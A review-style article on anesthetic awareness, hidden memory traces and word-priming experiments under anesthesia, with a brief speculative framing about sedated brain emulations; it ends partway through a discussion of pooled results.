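# Implicit memory and lasting psychological harm after anesthetic awareness, and what they imply for sedated brain emulations

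## Memory, anesthesia and the idea of a hidden trace

General anesthesia is a drug-induced state that should keep a patient from experiencing an operation and from remembering it. Occasionally, a patient wakes during surgery and remembers it afterward. Some of these patients develop post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), in which a person re-experiences a traumatic event through flashbacks or nightmares, avoids reminders of it, and has heightened arousal, such as poor sleep or a readiness to startle. A surgical patient with PTSD might avoid reminders by refusing any further operation.

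Another kind of failure is harder to see, because an event that a patient never reports might still change that patient for the worse. The same might be true of a whole-brain emulation, a computer model meant to reproduce a particular brain's function from its structure. Nobody has built one of a human brain, but if such an emulation went through something distressing while sedated, it might have nothing to report afterwards and yet differ from what it would otherwise have been. A *hidden trace* is a lasting change in a brain or an emulation, caused by an event that nobody reports, that can affect later states.

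### Explicit memory, implicit memory and priming

Explicit memory is memory that a person can consciously recall or recognize and report, such as what they ate for breakfast. Implicit memory is an effect of a past event on later behavior, thought or feeling without conscious recall of the event. For example, someone may hum a tune without remembering that they heard it in a shop earlier that day, and someone bitten by a dog at the age of two may tense up at barking without remembering the bite.

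Priming is a change in the response to a stimulus caused by earlier exposure to it or to something related. Someone who walks past a bakery and is then asked to complete the letters BRE is a little more likely to write "bread" than "break", whether or not they think of the bakery. Psychologists like such tests because they don't require the person to remember anything. Most experiments on anesthetized patients look for small effects of this kind, which are very different from the lasting psychological harm that people worry about.

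A drug could plausibly block one sort of memory and spare another. Linassi, Obert and colleagues (2021), in *Implicit Memory and Anesthesia*, place explicit memory in the hippocampus and implicit memory in the amygdala, a neighboring structure involved in fear. The amygdala fits emotional learning better than it fits word priming, which psychologists generally tie to the cortex.

### What anesthesia is made of

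General anesthesia has several components, which anesthesiologists mostly produce with separate drugs. A hypnotic such as propofol or sevoflurane takes away consciousness. Opioids such as fentanyl dull pain. A muscle relaxant (a neuromuscular blocking drug) keeps the body still by acting on the muscles, without sedating the brain. Amnesia comes partly from the hypnotic and partly from benzodiazepines such as midazolam, which many patients receive before the operation.

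*Retrospective analysis of cases of intraoperative awareness* (Deis, Schnetz and colleagues, 2020) describes a case from a hospital group in Pittsburgh that involved all of these. A man in his thirties having spine surgery received midazolam and fentanyl beforehand, propofol to make him unconscious, rocuronium to paralyze him, and sevoflurane and the opioid remifentanil during the three-and-a-half-hour operation. About ten minutes before the team turned him onto his back, the remifentanil was stopped, and by then the sevoflurane had fallen to between half and two-thirds of its earlier level. He later recalled events from near the end of the operation. The reviewers rated this only as possible awareness, but the hypnotic could plausibly have become too weak to keep him unconscious while the relaxant still kept him from moving.

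The opposite also occurs, when patients are conscious during surgery but remember little of it. In one study of anesthesia with midazolam and the opioid alfentanil, 23 of 32 patients responded to spoken commands with a hand that the muscle relaxant had not reached, and only three remembered anything of the surgery. *Isolated forearm technique* (Linassi, Zanatta and colleagues, 2018) reports that the study described the method as "general amnesia" rather than general anesthesia. General anesthetics also do not completely block the brain's processing of pain, even in a patient who is unconscious and still, according to *Machines, mathematics, and modules*, a 2024 review of pain under anesthesia.

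A 2026 review, *Ketamine Across the Dose–State Continuum*, separates consciousness (experience of any kind) from connectedness (experience of the surroundings) and from responsiveness (visible behavior). A dreamer, for example, is conscious but disconnected. *Foundations of Human Consciousness* describes an experiment in which researchers gave 39 healthy men propofol or dexmedetomidine, a sedative, until they stopped responding, then woke them and interviewed them immediately. Most reported some inner experience from the unresponsive period. So a patient might have an unpleasant experience under anesthesia without perceiving the surgery. The literature, however, concentrates on *connected consciousness*, which is experience of the surroundings during anesthesia, whether or not the patient later remembers it.

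Emulated sedation means changing an emulation's parameters to imitate the effects of a sedative or anesthetic drug. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging neural circuits and clinical outcomes*, explain that propofol and sevoflurane strengthen inhibition at GABA-A receptors, ketamine blocks excitation at NMDA receptors, and dexmedetomidine reduces activity in a brainstem center that supplies noradrenaline. They conclude that drug-induced unconsciousness is a range of brain states rather than one. An operator imitating propofol might turn up every simulated GABA-A current. An operator who only cut the signals to the emulation's simulated muscles would be imitating the paralytic rocuronium, which would stop all reports but leave everything else running as before.

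### Monitoring depth, and asking during the operation

The most common depth monitor uses a proprietary formula to compute the bispectral index (BIS), a number from 0 to 100, from forehead EEG. Lower numbers indicate deeper anesthesia, and the usual target is 40 to 60. *Protocol for the BAG-RECALL clinical trial* (Avidan, Palanca and colleagues, 2009) reviews two earlier trials in patients at high risk of waking. In one, BIS-guided anesthesia lowered the rate of definite awareness by 0.74 percentage points compared with usual care. The other compared BIS guidance with alarms on the concentration of anesthetic gas, and each group had two cases of definite awareness. These results plausibly mean that any alarm helps, but the second trial was too small to rule out a modest advantage for BIS.

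BIS can understate or overstate how conscious a person is. When researchers gave awake volunteers a muscle relaxant and no hypnotic, their BIS fell to as low as 44, as Pandit (2025) recounts in *Movements During Intended General Anesthesia and Psychologically Traumatic Accidental Awareness*. Judged by that reading, they would have seemed well anesthetized, but they were fully conscious. This may be partly because muscle activity contaminates the recording and raises BIS, so paralysis lowers it. Ketamine causes the opposite error. *Ketamine Across the Dose–State Continuum* reports that in patients kept steady near 40 with propofol, a dose of 0.5 mg/kg raised the average BIS to 63.5, but the rise did not mean that they were waking.

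The isolated forearm technique is more direct. Before giving the muscle relaxant, the anesthesiologist inflates a cuff on the patient's upper arm above arterial pressure to keep the drug out of the forearm. That hand still works while the rest of the body is paralyzed, so someone can ask the patient to squeeze. Linassi and colleagues counted a response when a patient moved to a spoken instruction and the staff verified it, or when a patient moved spontaneously and purposefully. They did not count reflexes or random twitches.

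Researchers dispute what a squeeze means. Pandit points out that these patients almost never use the free hand to raise the alarm, but lie still through the surgery until someone asks them to move their fingers. Two studies of 300 patients who had received no relaxant, at similarly light levels of anesthesia, found nobody who obeyed a command, though such patients do jerk when the surgeon cuts. Pandit suggests that paralysis itself arouses the brain, because its commands to move produce no feedback that anything moved. If he is right, the technique partly creates the state it detects. Even so, a person who moves the hand on request has understood a sentence, which is hard to reconcile with complete unconsciousness but is not evidence of pain or fear.

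A hand that stays still is also ambiguous. Pandit takes repeated failure to respond as firm assurance that anesthesia is adequate. Linassi and colleagues are more cautious, because a patient may hear the instruction but have a forearm too weak to obey it. A patient absorbed in a nightmare would presumably not respond either.

### Asking afterwards

The standard test for explicit memory is the modified Brice questionnaire, a short structured interview. In the version that Avidan and colleagues print, the interviewer asks for the last thing the patient remembers before going to sleep, the first thing after waking, and anything in between. The interviewer then asks whether the patient dreamed, whether the dreams were disturbing, and what the worst thing about the operation was. Asking only whether the patient "was awake" would miss people who are unsure what to call their experience. The trial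 staff ask these questions within 72 hours of surgery and again at 30 days, because a single early interview misses cases. Three experts who do not know which kind of monitoring the patient had then judge each account as definite awareness, possible awareness or none, looking for memories of events that could only have happened in the operating room.

The Brice interview detects awareness with recall, which is consciousness during intended general anesthesia that the patient later remembers. The Cochrane review *Anaesthetic interventions for prevention of awareness during surgery* (2016) reserves the word "awareness" for this and uses "wakefulness" for consciousness that the patient does not remember. No interview can detect wakefulness, and the Brice interview was not designed to detect implicit memory.

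How hard researchers look makes a great difference to how much recall they find. Deis and colleagues collected these rates:

| Method of finding recall | Rate |
|---|---|
| Structured interviews in trials of awareness | 0.25% definite, a further 0.32% possible |
| Review of charts at one institution | 0.023% |
| UK national audit | 0.0051% |
| Surveys of practitioners | 0.0043% and 0.0065% |
| Staff flags in Pittsburgh's electronic records | 0.0011% |

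The last row represents seven cases in 647,009 general anesthetics, which Deis and colleagues themselves believe is a serious undercount. The usual figure for surgical patients in general, 0.1 to 0.2%, comes from a large multicenter American study. The rate is higher in some groups. Sobot Novakovic, Cuk and colleagues (2023), in *Accidental Awareness Under General Anesthesia During Cesarean Section*, interviewed 1,161 women and found 12 (1.03%) with memories from the operation. The rate is also higher with muscle relaxants. Pandit notes that in the UK audit it was 1 in 8,000 among patients who had received a relaxant and 1 in 136,000 among those who had not.

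### Why hand responses outnumber memories

Linassi and colleagues pooled 22 forearm studies and found that 393 of 1,131 patients, or 34.8%, had responded at some point. This is far higher than the 0.1 to 0.2% who remember being awake. Taken at face value, the two figures would mean that hundreds of patients are awake for every one who remembers.

Forgetting explains part of the gap. Benzodiazepines and hypnotics impair memory formation at doses that do not reliably abolish consciousness, so a patient can follow an instruction and have no memory of it two hours later. But the two figures also come from very different patients. The reviewers judged 16 of the 34 drug regimens in the forearm studies to be light. Many of the patients were having cesareans, for which anesthesiologists often keep doses low, and some studies deliberately held BIS at 55 or above. Results varied widely across the 22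 studies, only seven of which were randomized.

A fairer comparison stays inside the forearm studies. Investigators checked 485 of those patients for explicit recall and found it in 30, or 6.2%, which is already at least thirty times the usual rate. Adding up the review's study-by-study figures gives 203 hand responses among the same 485. The ratio is then about seven to one. (The two groups need not overlap neatly: the review lists one study with five cases of recall and no hand responses at all.)

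Newer studies of routine practice give lower response rates. In *Incidence of Connected Consciousness after Tracheal Intubation* (2017), 12 of 260 patients (4.6%) responded shortly after the breathing tube went in. The University of Sydney's *During general anaesthesia, 1 in 10 people may be 'conscious' following intubation* (2022) reports that about one in ten responded in a later study of 338 people aged 18 to 40, and that none of them remembered the commands. Scimex's article of the same title adds that one participant clearly recalled the surgery. Five to ten percent is therefore the better estimate for ordinary operations, though it covers only the minutes around intubation, which is a strong stimulus. That is still somewhere between 25 and 100 times the rate of recall, so most people who respond to a voice under anesthesia will honestly say afterwards that they remember nothing.

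### Distress and trace

A patient may or may not have suffered at the time, and either way the event may or may not have left a trace, which gives four possible cases. "Trace" here includes ordinary memory, and a trace is hidden only when the person cannot report the event.

| | A trace remains | No trace remains |
|---|---|---|
| **Distress at the time** | A paralyzed patient wakes in terror. Later she remembers it, or remembers nothing and panics when a mask comes near her face. | A patient is in pain for two minutes. The drugs erase the episode, and her later life is just as it would have been. |
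| **No distress at the time** | A patient registers a word or a sound without feeling anything, and it shifts a later response. | The patient has no bad experience and keeps nothing. This is what anesthesia aims at. |

The postoperative interview reliably identifies only distress that the patient remembers. Experiments that play words to anesthetized patients can show that a memory trace formed, but the words are usually neutral and nobody supposes that hearing them was distressing. The forearm technique detects connected consciousness as it happens, but it doesn't show whether the patient was distressed or whether the experience had any lasting effect.

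A later effect therefore does not prove that the patient suffered during surgery, because a brain might learn something without any conscious experience. A patient who comes out of surgery cheerful and unchanged may still have had a terrible few minutes, which would have been bad for her while they lasted even though no follow-up would detect them.

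## Experiments that play words to anesthetized patients

In 1965 Bernard Levinson, a psychiatrist who had once worked as an anesthetist, reported an experiment on ten dental patients under thiopentone, nitrous oxide and ether. He staged a crisis partway through surgery (Wang, Deeprose and colleagues, 2013, *Psychology in the operating theatre*). "Stop the operation," he said. "I don't like the patient's colour." He added that the patient's lips were much too blue and that he was going to give more oxygen. The surgery then continued as normal.

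A month later, none of the ten could consciously remember the operation. Levinson hypnotized them and guided them back to the operation. Four repeated his words almost exactly, four more gave a partial account, and eight of the ten became markedly anxious. They seemed to have kept a frightening memory for a month without knowing it.

The experiment is too weak to establish that. Levinson had no comparison group of patients whose operations were uneventful, so nobody knows how many of those would also have described an emergency under hypnosis. He also both spoke the words and conducted the hypnosis, so he could have hinted at the answer without meaning to. Hypnosis makes this problem worse, because hypnotized people tend to produce more details, both true and false, and to become more confident in all of them. Hinting is a less likely explanation for a near-verbatim sentence than for a vague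 sense of alarm, but a questioner who knows the sentence may accept a loose match. A better experiment would have used a second hypnotist who did not know which patients had heard the crisis.

Later researchers have played neutral words instead of alarming ones, compared them with words they didn't play to the patient, and avoided hypnosis.

### How a modern experiment works

Most of these experiments use word-stem completion, in which people complete the first letters of a word with whatever comes to mind. For example, a French patient might hear *motard* (motorcyclist) during surgery. If patients who heard the word later complete MOT as *motard* more often than they would have otherwise, they have kept some trace of it.

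Iselin-Chaves, Willems and colleagues (2005), in *Investigation of Implicit Memory during Isoflurane Anesthesia for Elective Surgery*, followed this design with 48 patients in Geneva. They divided 60 six-letter words into three sets of 20, matched for how common the words were and how often people came up with them unprompted. Each patient heard two of the sets. The researchers used the stems of the third set to measure how often the patient would produce a listed word by chance, which is called the base rate. They rotated the sets so that each word was played to only some patients. Otherwise, patients might have seemed to remember a set just because its words were easier. The researchers also avoided obvious answers, such as by using the stem BAL for *ballot*, which is rarer in French than *ballon* (a ball) or *balcon* (a balcony).

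Once a patient stopped responding to the instruction to open their eyes, a computer began playing 40 words through closed headphones. It repeated each word 25 times in a row, which took 100 seconds, and the full list took 70 minutes. Meanwhile, a monitor that the anesthesiologist couldn't see recorded the bispectral index (BIS) every 15 seconds. Andrade (2005) points out in *Does Memory Priming during Anesthesia Matter* that repeating each word consecutively lets researchers estimate how deeply anesthetized the patient was when that word played. If they cycle through the whole list repeatedly, each word plays at many different depths.

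The memory test came 28 hours later on average. The researchers first asked whether the patients remembered any words or anything else from the operation, and none did. The patients then heard the stems and had 30 seconds to complete each one. For comparison, 24 awake volunteers listened to the same recordings in a quiet room and took the same test.

Some teams instead ask patients to say yes or no to whole words, guessing if necessary. Others measure how fast patients read a story played during surgery, or ask for examples of a category such as fruit. Münte, Schmidt and colleagues, in *Implicit memory for words played during isoflurane- or propofol-based anesthesia*, used lexical decision, in which people judge whether a string of letters is a real word.

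### Separating recollection from automatic influence

A patient might complete MOT as *motard* because the word simply came to mind, or because she dimly remembers a voice repeating it. Only the first is implicit memory. In 1991 the psychologist Larry Jacoby proposed *process dissociation*, a method of separating the two in which people take the same kind of test under two sets of instructions.

Under the *inclusion* instructions, patients complete the stem with a word they remember hearing or, failing that, with the first word that comes to mind. Under the *exclusion* instructions, they must avoid any word they remember hearing and give another one. Let R be the probability that a patient deliberately recollects a played word, and let A be the probability that the word comes to mind automatically when she does not recollect it. Let I and E be the proportions of stems that she completes with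 played words under inclusion and exclusion. Then:

I = R + A(1 − R)

E = A(1 − R)

Under inclusion, there are two ways to reach the played word. The patient may recollect it, or she may fail to recollect it and produce it anyway. Under exclusion only the second way is left, because a patient who recollects the word will reject it. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives R, and rearranging the second then gives A:

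R = I − E

A = E / (1 − R)

In an invented example, patients produce played words for 40% of stems under inclusion and 36% under exclusion. R is 0.40 − 0.36 = 0.04, so they deliberately recollect about one word in 25. A is 0.36 / 0.96 = 0.375. The method assumes that the two processes are independent and that changing the instructions affects only what patients do with a recollected word.

### Why guessing matters

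Much of an A of 0.375 may be luck rather than implicit memory. Suppose patients complete 30% of stems with the listed word even when nobody has played it, so the base rate is 0.30. A patient who wore earplugs throughout would then score 0.30 under both instructions, and the equations would give her an A of 0.30. So researchers have to compare A with the base rate, and only the excess, here 0.075, could reflect memory.

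The psychologist Axel Buchner and his colleagues built guessing into the equations themselves. In their version, if a patient neither recollects a word nor has it come to mind through memory, she may still guess it, with probability G:

I = R + (1 − R)[A + (1 − A)G]

E = (1 − R)[A + (1 − A)G]

With G at 0.30, the invented example gives the same R as before, but A is now (0.375 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30), or about 0.107. This is higher than the raw difference of 0.075 because patients would have guessed some of the remembered words anyway.

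The correction matters even more when people guess differently under the two instructions. A team at the Charité hospital in Berlin found this in a study that enrolled 160 surgical patients and analyzed 119. For stems whose words had played during surgery, patients gave the listed word 15% of the time under inclusion and 10% under exclusion. Jacoby's equations then give an R of 0.05 and an A of 0.11, both statistically significant. But for stems whose words had never played, the rates were 16% and 10%, which give an R of 0.06, so the patients would seem to have deliberately recollected words they had never been played. Presumably they became more cautious when told to avoid words, and gave fewer of the listed ones whether or not those had been played. When the team accounted for guessing, its estimates of R and A both fell to zero.

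The same researchers reanalyzed four earlier studies. In three of them, all of which had seemed to show deliberate recollection, the evidence for either kind of memory disappeared. In the fourth, the Geneva study, the evidence of implicit memory remained, but the estimate of A fell from 0.15 to 0.04.

### Studies that found memory

*Information processing during general anesthesia* (Bonebakker, Bonke and colleagues, 1996) reports two experiments in Rotterdam with 80 patients each. The patients heard a few words while awake before the operation and others under isoflurane and nitrous oxide, starting five minutes after the first incision. Afterwards they completed word stems under exclusion instructions. In the first experiment, patients tested on the day of surgery completed 23% of stems with words played during the operation, against 14% for words they had never heard. A day later the figures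 were 21% and 15%. In the second experiment they were 20% and 14%. Patients were also slightly better than chance at saying whether they had heard a word before. In the first experiment they said yes to 20% of the words from surgery and 11% of the new ones.

The result appeared twice, which is reassuring, but these experiments are weaker evidence of *unconscious* memory than Bonebakker and colleagues hoped. They expected patients to exclude the words they had heard while awake but not the words from surgery, which would show that only the words heard while awake were consciously available. In the first experiment, patients recognized 75% of the words they had heard while awake, yet gave those words as completions no less often than words they had never heard. If patients don't follow the exclusion instruction for words they plainly remember, their failure to exclude the words from surgery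 is weak evidence that those memories were unconscious.

The second experiment also compared words played once with words played 30 times. Among the 57 patients who heard both kinds, words played once affected stem completion but words played 30 times did not. Bonebakker and colleagues called the lack of effect after 30 presentations probably spurious, but concluded from the other result that a single presentation is enough. It would be more natural to suspect both results. In another 23 patients, for whom every word played only once, the difference from unplayed words was not significant.

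The Rotterdam team had no depth monitor and acknowledged that some patients might have been only lightly anesthetized for part of the time. Lubke, Kerssens and colleagues (1999), in *Dependence of explicit and implicit memory on hypnotic state in trauma patients*, addressed this by recording BIS while words played to people having emergency surgery for injuries. Such patients have often lost blood, and anesthesiologists may have to give them less anesthetic to keep their blood pressure up. Across 96 patients, BIS averaged 53 but ranged from 21 to 96, and a person at 96 may be wide awake. Memory became less likely as anesthesia deepened. Between 40 and 60, the usual target, patients showed implicit but not explicit memory, and below 40 the effect was no longer statistically detectable. However, BIS explained only a small part of the differences between patients, so other factors also mattered.

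Two later studies by overlapping teams tested patients under lighter anesthesia, one in women having emergency cesareans with BIS above 70 and the other in patients with BIS of 60 to 70 before their surgery began. Both groups gave played words more often than chance under inclusion and less often than chance under exclusion, but they could not consciously recall or recognize any of them. The researchers proposed a weak form of explicit memory that people can use without being aware of it. Iselin-Chaves and colleagues suggested instead that the patients might have rejected any word that came to mind too easily, which would lower the exclusion score without any recollection.

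The Geneva patients were having planned operations, and their anesthesia was usually adequate by the monitor's standard, with an average BIS of 49. They completed 15% of stems with played words under both instructions, against a base rate of 12%. Jacoby's equations gave these automatic scores at each depth:

| BIS while the word played | Share of words | Automatic score (base rate 0.12) |
|---|---|---|
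| 61–80 (light) | 18.5% | 0.18 |
| 41–60 (adequate) | 51% | 0.17 |
| 21–40 (deep) | 28.5% | 0.14 |

The first two scores were significantly above the base rate and the third was not. Iselin-Chaves and colleagues concluded that implicit memory persists under adequate anesthesia but not under deep anesthesia. Their conclusion looks plausible, but a significant result at one depth and a nonsignificant result at another don't show that memory differs between the two. The gap between 0.17 and 0.14 is small, and the patients' average BIS did not correlate with their memory scores.

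The Geneva study predates the Berlin team's criticism of Jacoby's equations, but a later group started from the corrected ones. In 2013 Flouda, Pandazi and colleagues reported on 100 patients, half under propofol and half under sevoflurane, and 50 awake people. They used Buchner's model and still found memory for words played at BIS 61–80 and at 41–60, so guessing alone does not explain all of the positive results.

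The most interesting positive studies may be those by Catherine Deeprose, Jackie Andrade and colleagues, because they bear on why some patients learn and others don't. In *Unconscious learning during surgery with propofol anaesthesia* (2004), they played 14 words to 64 day-surgery patients, repeating each word 15 times over a minute. Half the patients heard the words before the surgeon began, and half heard them during surgery. Only the words played during surgery had an effect, although anesthesia was adequately deep and steady in both periods. They reported replicating the result with propofol and nitrous oxide in *Unconscious auditory priming during surgery with propofol and nitrous oxide anaesthesia* (2005).

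One explanation is that surgery releases adrenaline and related stress hormones, which strengthen memory through the amygdala. In awake people, a dose of adrenaline can improve memory even for neutral material. If this also happens under anesthesia, the most painful parts of an operation may be the most likely to leave a memory trace. The Geneva study found no such effect, but it was unlikely to detect one because it played 91% of its words before the incision.

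### Studies that found none

The Berlin study is the most informative of the null results. Researchers played 20 words to each patient, 40 times each, and found no sign of memory even before applying any model. The corrected estimate of A was zero, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.02. This range excludes even the modest 0.04 that remained after reanalysis in Geneva, so the null result was not just due to having too few patients.

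The Berlin patients were more deeply anesthetized, though, with a median BIS of 32.5, which is below the usual target. The Geneva team did not find memory at that depth either. The Berlin patients had also taken midazolam beforehand, while the Geneva patients had taken no premedication. The Berlin team noted that midazolam seems to affect explicit memory more than implicit memory. But when Linassi and colleagues pooled data, implicit memory was less likely in patients who had taken a benzodiazepine such as midazolam, so the premedication may have contributed to the Berlin team's negative result.

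Kerssens, Klein and colleagues (2001), in *Auditory information processing during adequate propofol anesthesia monitored by electroencephalogram bispectral index*, tested memory in patients having planned surgery. They adjusted the propofol to keep BIS between 40 and 60, the range in which other teams had reported memory, instead of only recording BIS. The patients showed neither explicit nor implicit memory for familiar words. Kerssens and colleagues suggested that a stable, adequate level of anesthesia may prevent memories from forming. However, their patients gave examples of categories rather than completing word stems, so the choice of test might also explain why their results differed from the other teams'.

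Ian Russell and Michael Wang also reported no memory for information presented during surgery, in 1997 under what they judged to be adequate general anesthesia and in 2001 under entirely intravenous anesthesia. They used the isolated forearm technique, which is a stricter check than BIS because experimenters ask each patient directly instead of estimating consciousness from an average relationship between EEG and responsiveness. A null result in patients who passed this check fits the idea that other studies included patients who were awake without anyone noticing.

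### Could the patients have been briefly awake?

On this view, patients learn nothing while unconscious. The anesthetic occasionally becomes too light for a minute or so, and the patient hears a few words while partly conscious. The drugs then remove any conscious memory of hearing them. When the next day's test detects implicit memory of the words, the researchers attribute it to learning while unconscious.

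This explanation is hard to dismiss, and Iselin-Chaves and colleagues raised it about their own results because they recorded BIS only every 15 seconds and averaged it over the 100 seconds that each word lasted. A word with an average BIS of 55 might have played partly at 50 and partly at 70. BIS can also fall into the forties in someone who is paralyzed but fully awake, so a patient might be conscious throughout a word that researchers class as "adequate."

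Comparing the studies also shows some support for it:

| Study | Main anesthetic | BIS | Memory for words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lubke and colleagues | Isoflurane | Averaged 53, ranged from 21 to 96 | Yes at 40–60, not detected below 40 |
| Iselin-Chaves and colleagues | Isoflurane in 47 of 48 | Averaged 49, ranged from 22 to 73 | Yes above 40, not detected at 21–40 |
| Flouda and colleagues | Propofol or sevoflurane | Recorded during word presentation | Yes at 61–80 and at 41–60 |
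| Deeprose and colleagues (2004) | Propofol | Adequate and steady | Yes during surgery, no before it |
| Kerssens and colleagues | Propofol | Held between 40 and 60 | No |
| Berlin team | Propofol with remifentanil | Median 32.5 | No |

Memory appears most readily when anesthesia was light or variable, and it is absent when an anesthesiologist held BIS steady or when anesthesia was deep. The pattern is similar in other kinds of tests. In one study, patients recognized words played under 1.2% sevoflurane but not under 1.5% or 2%. In another, hearing a story sped up later reading of it if anesthesia had been light to moderate, but not if it had been deep. Brief awakenings would produce this pattern, but so would a gradual weakening of unconscious learning as the dose rose, so the relationship with depth can't distinguish between the two explanations.

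The choice of drug may also explain the disagreement. Both null studies in the table used propofol, while the Geneva and trauma patients mostly received isoflurane. Iselin-Chaves and colleagues pointed out that the two drugs act differently in the brain. But Deeprose and colleagues did find memory under propofol.

Their studies are also the best evidence against brief awakenings. According to Wang and colleagues, the patients had received no muscle relaxant, so they could have moved or spoken if they had woken, and none did. This is good evidence against a full awakening in distress. It is weaker evidence against a quieter one, because patients in forearm studies rarely move until someone asks them to. Those patients were paralyzed except for the forearm and may behave differently, but a lack of spontaneous movement is still weaker evidence of unconsciousness than a failure to respond to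 repeated commands.

Wang and colleagues also cite a 2009 study by Kerssens and two colleagues, who reported preserved memory in patients having major orthopedic surgery under sevoflurane, with BIS guiding the dose. Eight years earlier, a team also led by Kerssens had found no such memory under BIS-guided propofol. So guiding the dose by BIS doesn't reliably prevent memory, although the drug and the surgery also differed between the studies.

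A rough calculation also counts against a single short awakening as the explanation for the Geneva result, because the patients would have needed many. The awake volunteers' automatic score was 0.08 above their base rate, and the patients' score was 0.04 above theirs. If the patients learned nothing while anesthetized and learned as well as the volunteers whenever they woke, they would have had to wake during about half of the 40 words, but fewer than a fifth of the words were played at a BIS above 60. Brief awakenings could still explain the result, because a few seconds of lighter anesthesia within a word's 100 seconds might be enough, and stress might make a surgical patient learn faster than a volunteer in a quiet room. Both scores are also imprecise.

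Brief awakenings probably explain some of the positive results, and perhaps most of those from trauma patients and cesareans, but they are less likely to explain all the positive results. To find out, researchers would have to repeat the word experiments while asking patients every minute or so to move an unparalyzed hand, and discard every word played around the time of a response.

If a patient wakes for a minute, hears something, forgets it completely and still responds differently the next day, her memory trace is just as hidden as one that formed while she was unconscious. Whether she was awake when it formed matters much more for whether she suffered at the time and for what an anesthesiologist should do. If the traces form during awakenings, a steadier dose would prevent both the experience and the trace, but if unconscious brains can learn, the anesthesia might have to be deeper than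 unconsciousness requires.

### How large the effect is

Even if every positive result is real, the effect is small. In Geneva, each patient completed 40 word stems whose words had played during surgery. They gave the played word for about six stems, compared with about five expected by chance, so an hour of repeated words produced roughly one extra completion per patient. In Rotterdam, the gain was about a quarter of a word out of three.

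Awake people don't show a much larger automatic effect. The volunteers in Geneva completed 49% of stems with played words under inclusion, compared with 17% for the 24 matched patients, but nearly all of this advantage came from deliberate recollection. Iselin-Chaves and colleagues judged the implicit component "comparable" in the two groups. With only 24 people in each, the study could easily have missed a real difference, but the results suggest that anesthesia removes explicit memory far more thoroughly than it removes priming.

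The effect can also persist after the drugs wear off. Bonebakker and colleagues found it a day after surgery, and they cite other teams who found memory effects after three to five days and after two weeks. Nobody in these studies looked for effects months or years later, when patients in case reports of lasting harm are still unwell.

Some researchers think small priming effects could still matter. Andrade writes that even this basic kind of learning can have profound effects on behavior. Wang and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which healthy adults walked away from a laboratory more slowly after reading words associated with old age. Other laboratories have since failed to reproduce that result, so it is a poor basis for worrying about surgical patients. Iselin-Chaves and colleagues were more cautious and left open whether implicit memory contributes to the anxiety, poor sleep and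 tiredness that some people have after an operation.

The word experiments can't answer that question, because researchers choose harmless words, such as *motard*. The Berlin team left out words that people strongly associated with threat. To the extent that the experiments hold up, they show that a patient who truthfully reports no memory can still have retained something. It would take different experiments to find out whether a frightening remark or a minute of pain leaves more of a trace than a neutral word does, or a different kind of trace.

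### Abstract and concrete words

The results might conflict partly because researchers have treated all words alike. The brain processes concrete words, such as "table," and abstract words, such as "justice," through partly different networks. If propofol and sevoflurane suppress different networks, each drug might block memory for one kind of word and spare the other. Istituto Neurologico Carlo Besta's *Memory Priming in General Anesthesia*, a registered trial in Milan, was designed to test this in patients having back surgery. For each drug, one group heard abstract words, one heard concrete words and one heard nothing.

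*Propofol and sevoflurane affect intra-operative memory formation of words differently* (Orena, Landucci and colleagues, 2021) reports the trial's results for 43 patients under propofol and 32 under sevoflurane. No patient's BIS rose above 60, and none remembered any words or events. Patients under propofol completed word stems with played words more often than with unplayed ones only when the words were concrete (p = 0.018), while those under sevoflurane did so only when the words were abstract (p = 0.027).

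If this is right, some experiments may have missed a real effect because they mixed the two kinds of word or happened to choose the wrong kind for their drug. It would also be evidence against brief awakenings as the explanation for the effect, since a patient who woke up would presumably hear both kinds of word equally well.

But the evidence is thin. With 75 patients in six groups, each group had only about a dozen people, and p-values like these two turn up fairly often by chance when researchers make several comparisons. The registered hypothesis was only that the two drugs would affect the two kinds of word differently. It did not specify which drug would spare which kind, so the opposite pattern would also have supported it. The researchers also tested the two drugs in consecutive experiments, which makes the comparison between drugs weaker than the comparisons between words. The registry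 lists 102 participants, 27 more than the published experiments include. Orena and colleagues call for larger samples.

In a newer trial, which Decentrialz lists as recruiting, researchers plan to play 20 common Italian words to patients under propofol, from the moment they stop responding until the end of surgery. A second group will have the same anesthetic without the words. The researchers will record propofol concentrations and EEG-based depth of anesthesia at set stages, and will test both groups 12 to 24 hours later with word stems, free recall and forced-choice recognition. Because the second group never hears the words, its scores will show how often patients given the same anesthetic guess them.

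## Pooled results and trials of spoken suggestions

Most of the word experiments tested only a few dozen patients. Experiments that small often miss a weak effect and sometimes seem to find one by chance. Researchers can reduce both problems with a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies. Some teams have also pooled trials that are more directly relevant to patients' welfare, in which patients hear soothing words or music during surgery and researchers measure their pain afterwards.

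### How long memory for words lasts

Merikle and Daneman (1996), in *Memory for Unconsciously Perceived Events*, combined 44 studies of 2,517 surgical patients. They separated indirect memory tests, such as word-stem completion, whose instructions don't mention the operation, from direct tests, whose instructions do. In a direct test, a patient might have to say whether *apple* or *house* was played during surgery. Merikle and Daneman accepted direct tests only if patients had to answer nearly every item, guessing if necessary, because "I don't remember" may express only a patient's belief that she has no memory. A forced-choice test can detect implicit memory because a patient may guess right more often than chance without feeling that she remembers anything.

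They expressed each result as a correlation, *r*, which is 0 if playing a word has no bearing on the later response and 1 if it determines the response completely. They then averaged the correlations, giving more weight to larger studies:

| Time since surgery | Indirect tests | Direct tests |
|---|---|---|
| Under 12 hours | .22 (11 studies, 548 patients) | .24 (1 study, 160 patients) |
| 12 to 36 hours | .02 (6 studies, 270 patients) | .15 (5 studies, 338 patients) |
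| Over 36 hours | .06 (7 studies, 224 patients) | −.03 (2 studies, 72 patients) |

A correlation of .22 is small. Its square is about .05, so playing the words explains roughly 5% of the variation in scores. Put another way, if half of all scores counted as high, about 61% of scores for played words would be high, against 39% for unplayed words. The .24 comes from the Rotterdam experiments.

The result for indirect tests within 12 hours is fairly solid. Merikle and Daneman calculated that it would take 96 unpublished studies with an average effect of zero to make the pooled result nonsignificant, and it's unlikely that so many existed. But this "fail-safe number" doesn't measure the quality of the published studies, and their individual correlations ranged from −.14 to .59. Without the study that reported .59, the average falls to .14, though it remains statistically significant.

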